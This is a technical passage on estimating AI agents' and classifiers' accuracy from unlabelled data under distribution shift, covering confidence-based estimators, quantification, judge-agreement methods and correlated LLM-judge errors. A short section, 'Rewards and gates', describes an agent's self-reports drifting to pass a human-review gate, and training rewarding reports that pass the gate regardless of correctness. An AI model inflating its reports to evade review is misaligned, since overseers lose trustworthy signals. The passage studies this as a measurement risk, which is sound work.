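Difference of confidences estimates accuracy better than plain average confidence whenever the model's overconfidence or underconfidence keeps its direction and is more than half as large as it was in testing. Suppose a model was overconfident by 8 points in testing and is overconfident by 5 in deployment. Average confidence is then 5 points too high, while difference of confidences subtracts the old 8 and ends up 3 points too low. Kivimäki and colleagues argue that difference of confidences can do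 better only if the shift makes the existing overconfidence or underconfidence worse, which is too strict.

In its full form, the method fits a regression that predicts accuracy from the change in confidence. This requires examples of shifted data with known outcomes, which developers usually create by distorting or resampling the old data. The regression may not carry over to other kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues fitted one on shifted images of familiar class members, then applied it to images of unfamiliar members. The regression reduced the average error from 24 points to 13, but thresholded confidence was off by only 10 without any fitting.

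### A test on census data

Most experiments create the shift artificially. Białek and colleagues used US census records from successive years, so nothing guaranteed that their assumption would hold. They trained classifiers on 2015 data for five yes-or-no prediction tasks in each of the 50 states, and fitted the accuracy estimators on 2016 data. They then estimated accuracy on blocks of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. After they removed small datasets and models that did worse than chance, 959 combinations of dataset and model remained, with more than 36,000 blocks.

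They expressed each error as a multiple of the standard error, the random variation in accuracy expected for a block of that size. If accuracy varied only by chance, assuming that it hadn't changed would give an average error of about 0.8.

| Method | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy hasn't changed | 1.68 | 2.96 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.73 |
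| Difference of confidences | 1.18 | 1.92 |
| Average confidence, recalibrated on old data | 1.13 | 1.87 |
| Importance weighting | 1.05 | 1.42 |
| PAPE | 0.99 | 1.31 |

Recalibrated average confidence provides most of the improvement in average error. PAPE's advantage over it is clearer in root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight. Thresholded confidence, which had outperformed the other methods in the 2022 comparison, barely improves on assuming no change.

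Three of the four authors worked for NannyML, a company that makes model-monitoring software, and they designed both the winning method and the test. The results come from tabular data, where relations between inputs and outcomes may change slowly from year to year. In a smaller check on a single dataset, every method became less accurate as the blocks shrank, and importance weighting lost the most accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues, who include two of the same NannyML authors, found that no method was consistently best in their tests on synthetic data under covariate shift. Average confidence did best in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

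### The same methods under both kinds of shift

Moreo ran methods for calibration, quantification and accuracy prediction under both kinds of shift, often adapting a method from one problem to another.

To simulate covariate shift, he used film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. He trained a classifier on one source to recognise positive reviews, then tested it on a mixture of that source and another. This gave six pairings, each tested with three language models: BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. For each pairing and model, he used 100 test samples of 250 reviews, which shifted gradually from only the training source to only the other source.

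For prior-probability shift, he used ten tabular datasets and four standard classifiers. He again drew 100 test samples of 250 items for each combination, but chose the share of positives in each sample at random between 0% and 100%.

The rankings nearly reversed in quantification. The next table gives average errors in percentage points for two of the tabular datasets, with logistic regression as the classifier. It also gives each method's average rank among the 13 methods across all the tabular tests, where lower is better. KDEy is a quantifier that models the distribution of scores for each class and finds the mixture of those distributions that best matches the new scores. TransCal is a calibration method for covariate shift that reweights old cases. Moreo averaged its scores to estimate the share of positives.

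| Method | White wine | Page blocks | Average rank, prior-probability shift | Result under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEy | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 | Poor |
| Expectation-maximisation | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 | Poor |
| Difference of confidences, adapted | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 | Near the top |
| Classify and count | 23.2 | 33.9 | 9.0 | Better than KDEy and expectation-maximisation |
| TransCal, adapted | 22.6 | 21.3 | 9.7 | Best |

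TransCal went from first place to last. Moreo concludes that anyone choosing a method should be fairly sure which kind of shift they face.

The reversal fits the theory, but the experiment's design probably exaggerates it. All three review collections contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the true share of positive reviews stayed close to 50% throughout the covariate-shift tests. A method that always estimated 50% would have been off by about 2.5 points. Under prior-probability shift, the same fixed estimate would have been off by 25 points on average, and TransCal's errors ranged from 15 to 24. TransCal's first place under covariate shift therefore doesn't show that it can follow a changing base rate. The two sets of tests also used different data and classifiers, so the kind of shift wasn't the only difference between them.

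Accuracy prediction showed no such reversal. The table gives average errors in percentage points for selected cases, and average ranks over all cases. LEAP is the system of equations described earlier for prior-probability shift.

| Test | Classifier | Assume no change | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 11.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
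| Rotten Tomatoes to IMDb | RoBERTa | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Page blocks | Logistic regression | 32.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Page blocks | Nearest neighbours | 33.6 | 23.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Yeast | Naive Bayes | 27.3 | 15.9 | 22.6 | 32.5 |
| Average rank, covariate shift (14 methods) | All | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Average rank, prior-probability shift (11 methods) | All | 7.2 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

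LEAP came first under prior-probability shift, but under covariate shift it did no better than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed. Difference of confidences came first under covariate shift and second under prior-probability shift. However, results varied widely between individual cases. When a classifier moved from Rotten Tomatoes to IMDb, its accuracy hardly changed, and every estimator in the table did worse than assuming no change.

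None of the four existing calibration methods designed for covariate shift beat Platt scaling, a standard method fitted only to the old data. Adapted methods, including difference of confidences and a version of average confidence, gave the best results.

Under prior-probability shift, expectation-maximisation generally performed best, especially after bias-corrected scaling. On page blocks with logistic regression, its root-mean-square calibration error was 10 points, compared with 37 for Platt scaling. But on the yeast data with naive Bayes, which is known for poorly calibrated scores, its error was 59 points, compared with 34 for Platt scaling, and bias correction didn't help.

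DMCal, one of Moreo's own calibration methods, did reasonably well under both kinds of shift. It finds the mixture of old success and failure reports that best matches the new reports, then uses that mixture to estimate the success rate for each score. The method still assumes fixed reporting behaviour, so its results on the reviews don't remove the need for an anchor.

Moreo describes difference of confidences as unexpectedly good in most cases across all three problems and both kinds of shift, but its average rank for calibration under prior-probability shift was 9.8 out of 16, about the same as Platt scaling. For the prior-probability-shift tests, he fitted the method's regression on old data resampled to have many different base rates, while for the covariate-shift tests he used plain random samples of the old data. The method therefore had an advantage under prior-probability shift,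 because it was fitted on examples of that shift before being tested on it. A developer could provide such examples only by already suspecting that kind of shift.

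## Using other information in place of labels

Prior-probability shift and covariate shift each assume that a whole relation between reports and outcomes has stayed the same since the old tests. A developer may trust only part of such a relation, or may have other information, such as verdicts from several other models or a success rate inferred from refunds.

### When only one outcome's reports stay fixed

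Suppose the agent fails in the same ways as before, with the same crashes and failing tests, but now succeeds at unfamiliar kinds of task. The reports from its failures would still be 70% low, 20% medium and 10% high, but the reports from its successes might be any mix.

The deployment counts then limit how many tasks can have failed. Since 70% of failures get a low report and only 46% of all reports are low, at most 0.46/0.70, or 66%, of the tasks failed, so at least 34% succeeded. If the distribution of reports among successes stays fixed instead, 60% of successes get a high report. Only 30% of all reports are high, so at most 0.30/0.60, or 50%, of the tasks succeeded.

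| Reports that stay fixed | Possible success rates |
|---|---|
| Neither outcome's | 0% to 100% |
| Failures' only | 34% to 100% |
| Successes' only | 0% to 50% |
| Both outcomes' | 40% |

The covariate-shift estimate of 58% is possible if only the reports for failures stay fixed, but impossible if the reports for successes stay fixed. With the example's sample sizes, each limit has a standard error of about three percentage points.

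Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. They observe a mixture of two components, know what one looks like, and estimate its share. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) gives the example of a radiation detector. A laboratory can measure the energies of gamma rays from caesium-137, but the background radiation varies from place to place.

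The data determine only the largest share that the known component could have. Zhu and colleagues, following Blanchard and colleagues (2010), write it in a form that comes to this for failures:

largest possible share = true share + (1 − true share) × smallest ratio,

where the ratio compares how often successes and failures produce the same report. If 60% of tasks really failed and reporting behaviour is unchanged, the smallest ratio is for low reports, 10% to 70%. The largest possible share is then 60% + 40% × (10/70), or 66%.

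The limit is exact when the smallest ratio is zero, meaning that failures sometimes produce a report that successes never do. This condition is called irreducibility. Without it, as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains, part of the unknown component could be indistinguishable from the known one, and the data can't show which component that part belongs to. In testing, the agent marked 10% of its successes low, so irreducibility would hold in deployment only if it had stopped doing so. Most existing methods assume irreducibility anyway. If 60% of the deployment tasks failed, their estimates of the failure rate would converge to 66% as the data grew.

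Knowing the success rate for one report also makes the answer exact. Zhu and colleagues' result implies that

share of failures = chance of failure after a low report × (0.46/0.70).

If 8.7% of low reports are successes, the overall success rate is again 40%. If 25% of them are successes, as in testing, the overall rate is 51%. This third answer combines part of each anchor, and it fits the deployment counts as well as 40% and 58% do.

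Rough knowledge also helps. For example, knowing that at least 5% of low reports are successes raises the minimum possible overall success rate from 34% to 38%. Zhu and colleagues prove that adding a valid limit of this kind never makes the estimate worse, even if the limit is loose.

### Several judges with independent errors

A developer could ask several judges whether each task succeeded, without knowing how reliable any of them is. Dawid and Skene studied this problem in 1979. They assumed that the judges are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a task succeeded, learning one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict another's.

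Three yes-or-no judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so only seven of them can vary independently. There are also seven unknowns: the success rate, three sensitivities and three false positive rates.

| Judges | Observed numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Equal numbers of equations and unknowns don't guarantee a solution, but here the equations can be solved if all three judges' verdicts carry some information. Two judges who agree more often than their approval rates would predict must both be responding to the true outcome, because by assumption they have nothing else in common. If π is the success rate and J is a judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, then

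covariance of two judges' verdicts = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂.

The product of judge 1's covariances with the other two judges, divided by the covariance between those two, equals π(1 − π) × J₁². The same calculation for each judge gives all the J values up to a common factor, which is enough to rank the judges.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) does this for any number of judges at once. It arranges the covariances in a matrix that has rank one apart from its diagonal, meaning that each off-diagonal entry is the product of two numbers from a list with one number per judge. The matrix's leading eigenvector recovers that list, which is why such methods are called spectral.

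A ranking doesn't give the success rate. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, obtain it from the judges' verdicts taken three at a time. They subtract each judge's approval rate from its verdict, multiply the three results for each task, and average over the tasks. In the notation used here, the average equals

π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃.

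Suppose 40% of tasks succeed and three judges make independent errors, each with the agent's sensitivity of 90% and false positive rate of 30%. Each judge approves 54% of tasks. Each pair of judges has a covariance of 0.0864, and the three-way average is 0.0104. Dividing the three-way average by the covariance raised to the power 1.5 cancels J and leaves (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)) = 0.41, so π is 40%. The covariance then gives J = 0.6, and the approval rate gives the sensitivity and false positive rate.

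Jaffe and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated base rate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks. True labels could make the error smaller for any given number of tasks, but would not improve the rate at which it shrinks.

### Telling the truth from its opposite

The verdicts would be the same if every success were a failure and every failure a success. In the example, the success rate would then be 60%, and each judge would approve 30% of successes and 90% of failures. No amount of unlabelled data can rule this out, so another assumption is needed. Parisi and Jaffe and their colleagues assume that most judges are better than chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that knowing this about one designated judge is enough.

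The same paper shows how two judges can be enough, using a method Hui and Walter published for medical tests in 1980. The developer splits the tasks into two groups, for example those with low and high confidence scores. Each group gives three observed numbers, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns (two success rates and four error rates). The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but the success rates must differ between the groups, and each judge's error rates must be the same in both. The condition on error rates would fail if the agent's most confident failures were the hardest for a judge to spot.

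### What shared mistakes do to the answer

Now suppose that 150 of the agent's 600 failures look just like successes. For instance, a patch might pass every visible test but mishandle an unusual input. Each judge approves 90% of the outputs that look right and 10% of those that look wrong, independently of the other judges.

The judges' real error rates are the same as before. Each judge still approves 90% of the 400 successes and 30% of the 600 failures, made up of 135 of the 150 convincing failures and 45 of the other 450. But the judges now agree much more often, and the method treats the extra agreement as accuracy.

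| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks each judge approves | 54% | 54% |
| Tasks on which all three agree | 51% | 73% |
| Estimated sensitivity (really 90%) | 90% | 90% |
| Estimated false positive rate (really 30%) | 30% | 10% |
| Estimated accuracy (really 78%) | 78% | 90% |
| Estimated success rate (really 40%) | 40% | 55% |

The method has measured how many tasks look successful. Its answer fits the shared-error data perfectly, so more tasks wouldn't expose the mistake. More judges of the same kind wouldn't expose it either, because they would all approve the same convincing failures.

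Extra judges can reveal shared errors when only some of the judges make them. Four judges give 15 equations for nine unknowns, and the six spare equations can be used to test the independence assumption. Parisi and colleagues analyse a "cartel" of judges who aim at a target other than the truth. The cartel raises the rank of the covariance matrix from one to two, but the weighted vote that Parisi and colleagues propose can still resist a small enough cartel.

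*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where a few pairs of judges share errors. Its method calculates each judge's accuracy from many trios and takes the median, so a minority of bad trios has little effect. The researchers tested it by using several rough sources to label a dataset. The F1 score, the usual form of the F-measure, was 64.8 with the standard method, 68.1 with the median and 71.8 when they measured the sources' accuracies directly on the same number of labelled examples. The median therefore closed about half of the gap between the standard method and direct measurement. The theory behind it assumes that each source shares errors with at most one other.

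### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models share training data and methods, so we expect many of them to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this on two leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

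Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Choosing the best model from each company therefore doesn't ensure independent errors. They also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Studies of AI judges find the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of those unanimous errors involved wrongly choosing the label "contradiction". The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The paper converts this into an effective number of judges:

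9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. For the same ten judges, the equivalent number was 3.4 on the UltraFeedback dataset and 2.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Judges' errors would be somewhat correlated even if the judges were conditionally independent, because they might all find failures harder to judge than successes. But this effect can be small. In the example, the error correlation is only 0.06 when the three judges are independent, compared with 0.48 when they share errors. The nine real judges are much closer to the second case.

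For agents, the most direct evidence comes from *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), in which four judges had to find the step where each of 60 failed runs went wrong. The judges split into two groups rather than giving four independent opinions. One group tended to pick early steps and was misled by decoys, while the other picked later steps and more often reported no mistake. The paper concludes that agreement among judges overstates their reliability unless it is measured across the two groups.

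Voting doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) therefore replaces conditional independence with assumptions about how accurate the models are, and accepts a range of answers. Such a range can be wide. If a judge approves 54% of tasks and is right at least 78% of the time, the success rate can differ from 54% by at most 22 points, so it lies between 32% and 76%. That range includes both of the original answers, 40% and 58%.

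### Answers that can't both be right

Logical rules can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Nothing is both, so if one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong. The same is true if one classifier calls a phrase a cat and another says it is not an animal, because every cat is an animal.

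One method treats each classifier's error rate and each phrase's true category as unknowns. It looks for the values that best satisfy a set of weighted rules. Some rules reward agreement between classifiers, and others assign errors when answers conflict. On four real datasets, the estimated accuracies were within a few percentage points of the true ones.

Constraints can also help distinguish correct answers from their opposites, which agreement alone can't do. For example, a phrase can't be both a city and an animal, but it can be neither. If every answer were reversed, this constraint would become the false rule that every phrase must be a city, an animal or both. Where the constraints aren't enough, Platanios and colleagues also assume that most classifiers are better than chance.

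The same reasoning gives a simple check on an agent. If it attempts each calculation twice and the two answers differ on 30% of tasks, at least one answer is wrong on each of those tasks, so its average success rate can't exceed 85%. There is no lower limit, because matching answers may both be wrong. Platanios and colleagues' method also treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, which makes it vulnerable to shared mistakes that break no rule.

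### When the success rate is already known

Sometimes the overall success rate is available from another source. A company might estimate it from refunds, for example, without knowing which tasks failed. Similarly, banks often have an estimate of the share of borrowers who will default on their loans but don't know which borrowers will.

*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) shows that many different corrections of the individual scores match the same known base rate. Suppose refunds show that the agent succeeded on 50% of its deployment tasks. The table gives several ways to correct its scores.

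| Rule | Low | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old scores | 25% | 78% | 93% | 58% |
| Multiply every score by the same factor | 21% | 67% | 80% | 50% |
| Subtract the same amount from every score | 17% | 70% | 85% | 50% |
| Assume prior-probability shift to 50% | 12.5% | 60% | 86% | 46% |
| Assume factorizable joint shift | 16% | 67% | 89% | 50% |
| Keep only the failures' reports fixed | 24% | 58% | 83% | 50% |
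| Keep only the successes' reports fixed | 11% | 62.5% | 100% | 50% |

Five of the rules match the known rate, but they imply anywhere from zero to about 60 failures among the 300 high reports. Prior-probability shift does not match the known rate because the deployment counts fit fixed reporting behaviour only at a success rate of 40%. A reliable outside rate of 50% would therefore be evidence against that assumption, and also against the assumption that every score has kept its meaning, which requires a rate of 58%.

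Factorizable joint shift combines the two assumptions. The share of tasks with a given report and outcome may change by one factor that depends only on the report and another that depends only on the outcome:

new share = old share × report factor × outcome factor.

The change is a prior-probability shift if all the report factors are equal, and a covariate shift if the outcome factors are equal. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026), which builds on work by Dong and colleagues, shows that any such change is equivalent to a prior-probability shift followed by a covariate shift. In the table, the first shift lowers the success rate from 70% to 57% with reporting behaviour fixed. The second changes the mix of reports while the success rate for each report stays at its new value, and this lowers the overall success rate to 50%.

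With two outcomes, factorizable joint shift multiplies the odds of success for every report by the same number. A known success rate determines that number. If the success rate is unknown, the assumption doesn't help to find it, because a suitable multiplier can produce any average success rate strictly between 0% and 100%, and the report factors can always be chosen to match the report counts seen in deployment. Tasche pointed out in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) that this kind of shift is not fully identifiable without new labels or further assumptions.

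Tasche's numerical example has a 17-grade credit score, an old default rate of 1% and a known new rate of 5%. He compared eight methods. Seven matched the new rate almost exactly, while the prior-probability-shift formula gave 6%. But the methods gave different estimates of how well the score would separate defaulters from other borrowers. In the old data, a random defaulter had an 80% chance of ranking as riskier than a random non-defaulter. For the new borrowers, the methods implied chances ranging from 80% to 95%.

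Tasche recommends methods that keep this chance at its old value, partly because they avoid underestimating the capital that banks must hold. Keeping the old value is another anchoring assumption, since nobody has measured how well the score ranks the new borrowers. The assumption also doesn't fully determine the results. One of the five methods that kept the old ranking ability gave a noticeably different result from the other four on a test calculation resembling the capital formula.

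### Borrowing calibration from another model

Kong and colleagues' method replaces the known success rate with a reference model assumed to be calibrated. It makes the smallest change it can to the agent's scores, so the correction depends on how it measures the size of a change. If the reference model always predicts 50%, the method with squared error subtracts the same amount from each score, as in the table's third row. With logarithmic loss, it multiplies the odds by a constant and gives the same scores as factorizable joint shift.

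The guaranteed improvement depends on the reference's accuracy. For the agent, subtracting eight points lowers the average squared error by 0.0067 if the true success rate is 50%, regardless of the success rate for each report. If the true rate is 58%, the same correction raises the error by 0.0067. Kong and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for an imperfect reference, which holds when the expected gain exceeds a penalty for the reference's miscalibration.

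A more informative reference gives different scores to different tasks and can correct more than the average. Kong and colleagues corrected three models that had been trained to follow instructions, using each model's base version from before that training as the reference. Base versions are usually less accurate but better calibrated. The table gives expected calibration errors in percentage points on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column shows temperature scaling fitted with labels.

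| Model and benchmark | Base reference | Before correction | After correction | Scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 6.1 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 3.6 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 13.5 | 16.9 | 5.7 | 11.1 |

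The correction, which was fitted without labels, helped in all six cases and beat scaling with labels in three. It worked least well for LLaMA, whose base version gave unusually many low-confidence answers and so provided less useful information.

Kong and colleagues also tried a reference that is calibrated by design. They shuffled the answer options and gave each the same probability. This reference reduced the calibration error much less than the base models did, because it contains no information about which questions are hard.

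In each test, the questions used to fit the correction came from the same benchmark as those used to evaluate it. The experiments therefore don't show whether a base model stays calibrated when the tasks change, which a developer would need to know after deployment. Kong and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge or a small labelled set to choose the reference. They also warn that the amount of computation grows with the number of possible reports and may be impractical for open-ended answers, which would include much of an agent's work.

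## How the assumption of fixed reporting behaviour fails

The 40% answer relies on the sensitivity of 90% and the false positive rate of 30% that the developers measured in testing. Suppose the agent still recognises 90% of its successes but now claims success on 45% of its failures. A true success rate of 20% would then produce the same claimed rate as before:

0.90 × 20% + 0.45 × 80% = 54%.

The correction would still return 40%, because it uses only the claimed rate and the old error rates.

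To find the error in general, put the new error rates into the equation for the claimed rate, then apply the correction with the old ones. If π is the true success rate,

corrected rate − π = [π × change in sensitivity + (1 − π) × change in false positive rate] / (old sensitivity − old false positive rate).

Each point added to the false positive rate therefore raises the estimate by (1 − π)/0.6 points. At a true success rate π of 20%, that is 1.33 points, so an increase of 15 points raises the estimate by 20. Losing a point of sensitivity lowers the estimate by only a third of a point, because few tasks succeed. The divisor, 0.6, is Youden's J, which also magnifies sampling error, but unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink with more data.

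The formula also accounts for the gap between the two original answers. If the true rate is 58%, sensitivity has fallen by about 10 points and the false positive rate by about 12, and these drops make the corrected rate 18 points too low.

Using all three confidence levels wouldn't necessarily expose the problem. If 20% of tasks succeed, and failures now produce low, medium and high reports 55%, 22.5% and 22.5% of the time, the counts are again 460, 240 and 300. All three equations still give a success rate of 40%. The corrected scores imply that 80% of high reports are right, when only 40% are.

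### A different mix of failures

A false positive rate is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose the agent claims success on 10% of its obvious failures, such as crashes, and 60% of its subtle ones.

| Kind of failure | Share claimed as successes | Test failures | Claims in testing | Deployment failures | Claims in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10% | 180 | 18 | 240 | 24 |
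| Subtle | 60% | 120 | 72 | 560 | 336 |
| All | | 300 | 90 (30%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |

The agent treats each kind of failure exactly as it did before. Its false positive rate rises because subtle failures have become more common.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies covering too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent a test's accuracy. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood glucose passes a threshold, and an imperfect test makes most of its mistakes on people close to that threshold.

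In one simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues lowered everyone's values while keeping the threshold fixed, which made the disease rarer. Sensitivity fell because the remaining cases were mostly mild and easy to miss, and specificity rose because most healthy people were now far from the threshold.

The quality of an agent's work could behave in the same way. If harder tasks lower the quality of all its work, the agent succeeds by smaller margins and fails more clearly. Sensitivity and the false positive rate then both fall, as they do under the 58% answer, and the corrected figure is too low. In the 20% example, harder tasks instead produce more near misses, and the corrected figure is too high. Knowing that the new tasks are harder therefore isn't enough to tell whether the corrected figure is too high or too low.

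The effect can be large in real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity, where it varied with prevalence, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. If the agent's specificity rose at that rate as its success rate fell from 70% to 40%, and its sensitivity didn't change, the correction would put the success rate at between 25% and 37% instead of 40%.

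A test's error rates can also vary with patients' other characteristics. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) found that the sensitivity or specificity of a cervical smear test varied with age, study setting and the result of a separate virus test in a study of 1,781 women. *Serology Assays Used in SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence Surveys Worldwide* warns of the same problem with COVID-19 antibody tests, and recommends reporting error rates by severity of disease and time since infection.

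A hypothetical case from Usher-Smith and colleagues shows why a nearly correct total can be misleading. A test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study comparing hospital patients who have the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. Among ordinary patients, 10% of whom have the infection, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. Correcting the positive rate with the hospital figures gives a prevalence of 12%, which is close because the effects of the lower sensitivity and lower specificity largely cancel. But a doctor using the hospital figures would think a positive result means a 78% chance of infection, when the real chance is 50%.

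### Failures the agent cannot notice

Some failures, like the convincing ones that misled the three judges, leave no trace that the agent can see. For example, a patch might break a service that exists only in production. The agent would then claim success 90% of the time, as often as it does after real successes.

The correction counts each of these failures as a success. Suppose they make up 200 of the agent's 800 failures, and the agent claims success on the other 600 at the old rate of 30%. Its overall false positive rate is then 45%. The correction returns 400 successes, the 200 real ones plus the 200 failures that look like them. If the agent claimed success on all 200 of these failures, the correction would count each as about 1.17 successes.

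The assumption can fail even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Even if the old labels are accurate and plentiful, they can't show how the agent reports a kind of failure that never occurred in the test tasks.

### A changed model, prompt or tool

An update can also change the agent's reports without changing its work. Suppose a fault in the agent's test runner deletes some of its logs, and the agent gives the affected tasks a low score. If this turns a third of high reports and a ninth of medium ones into low reports, whether or not the tasks succeeded, the original 1,000 test tasks would produce 460 low, 240 medium and 300 high reports. These counts match the deployment counts exactly, but the success rate would still be 70%.

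*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this ambiguity with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Low recorded activity can mean that customers have stopped listening, or that a failed database operation filled their activity counts with zeros.

The researchers simulated both changes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the customers. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old outcomes, so it treats the shift as a change in how the data were recorded. The table gives the average error of each estimate, where a perfect F1 score is 1.

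| What changed | Assume the score hasn't changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its own assumption was true. When both things changed, each did worse than assuming no change.

Experiments with AI judges show that replacing the model can also break the assumption. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the easy case, changing only the share of correct answers in the labelled set. As in the simulation by Lee and colleagues, the correction stayed nearly unbiased, with an average bias below 0.7 percentage points.

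Fiedler instead compared answers written by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J on biology answers was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, it was 0.18 and 0.53, respectively. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate model look worse, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

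Fiedler also simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. The judge's J was 0.3 for the first model. Once J reached 0.6 for the second, correcting both models' grades with shared error rates biased the comparison more than using the raw grades did. Developers who reuse an old agent's error rates for its successor take the same risk.

### Rewards and gates

The reports may also change because people act on them. Suppose the developers send every low report to a human reviewer, then adjust the agent's prompt so that fewer tasks need review. If half of the low reports become medium and the agent's work stays the same, the agent claims success on 86% of tasks instead of 72%. The correction then gives an estimated success rate of 93%, although the true rate is still 70%.

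Training can have the same effect by accident if it rewards reports that pass the gate whether or not the work is correct. Penalising the squared difference between the score and the outcome avoids this incentive, because the expected penalty is smallest when the score equals the true chance of success. But training on that penalty would still change how the agent reports its successes and failures, so the developers would have to remeasure the error rates.

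### A shift in classes is not a shift in correctness

For a classifier, "label shift" usually means a change in how common the true classes are. Lipton and colleagues proved their stability result for those classes, which doesn't imply that the classifier's correct answers receive the same confidence scores as before.

Suppose a model sorts support tickets into billing questions and bug reports, and gives each answer either high or low confidence.

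| True class | Share answered correctly | High confidence when correct | High confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Bug | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Billing tickets fall from 80% of all tickets in testing to 20% in deployment. The figures in the table stay the same, but most of the correct answers now concern bugs, where the model is less confident. The share of correct answers given with high confidence falls from 84% to 60%, while the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rises from 30% to 47%.

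These changes distort any estimate of the model's accuracy that assumes confidence given correctness is fixed. The model reports high confidence on 55% of the deployment tickets. Using the old rates of high confidence, 84% when the model is right and 30% when it is wrong, a developer would estimate its accuracy at 47%. The true figure is 64%. A developer who instead assumed that the model's labels given the true class are fixed would get the correct figure. The model labels 48% of the deployment tickets as billing, which implies that 20% really are, so its accuracy is 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 60%, or 64%.

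The two assumptions would agree if correct answers had the same mix of scores in both classes, and so did wrong answers. Experiments that resample images by class support methods for estimating class shares, but they aren't evidence that the distribution of an agent's reports after success, or after failure, stays fixed when the mix of tasks changes.

### Evidence from medical models

Doctors often treat sensitivity and specificity as properties of a test. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, examine when that is reasonable for a marker that forecasts disease, such as a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's. In their model, a person develops the disease under this rule:

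disease = (marker or alternative cause) and required cause.

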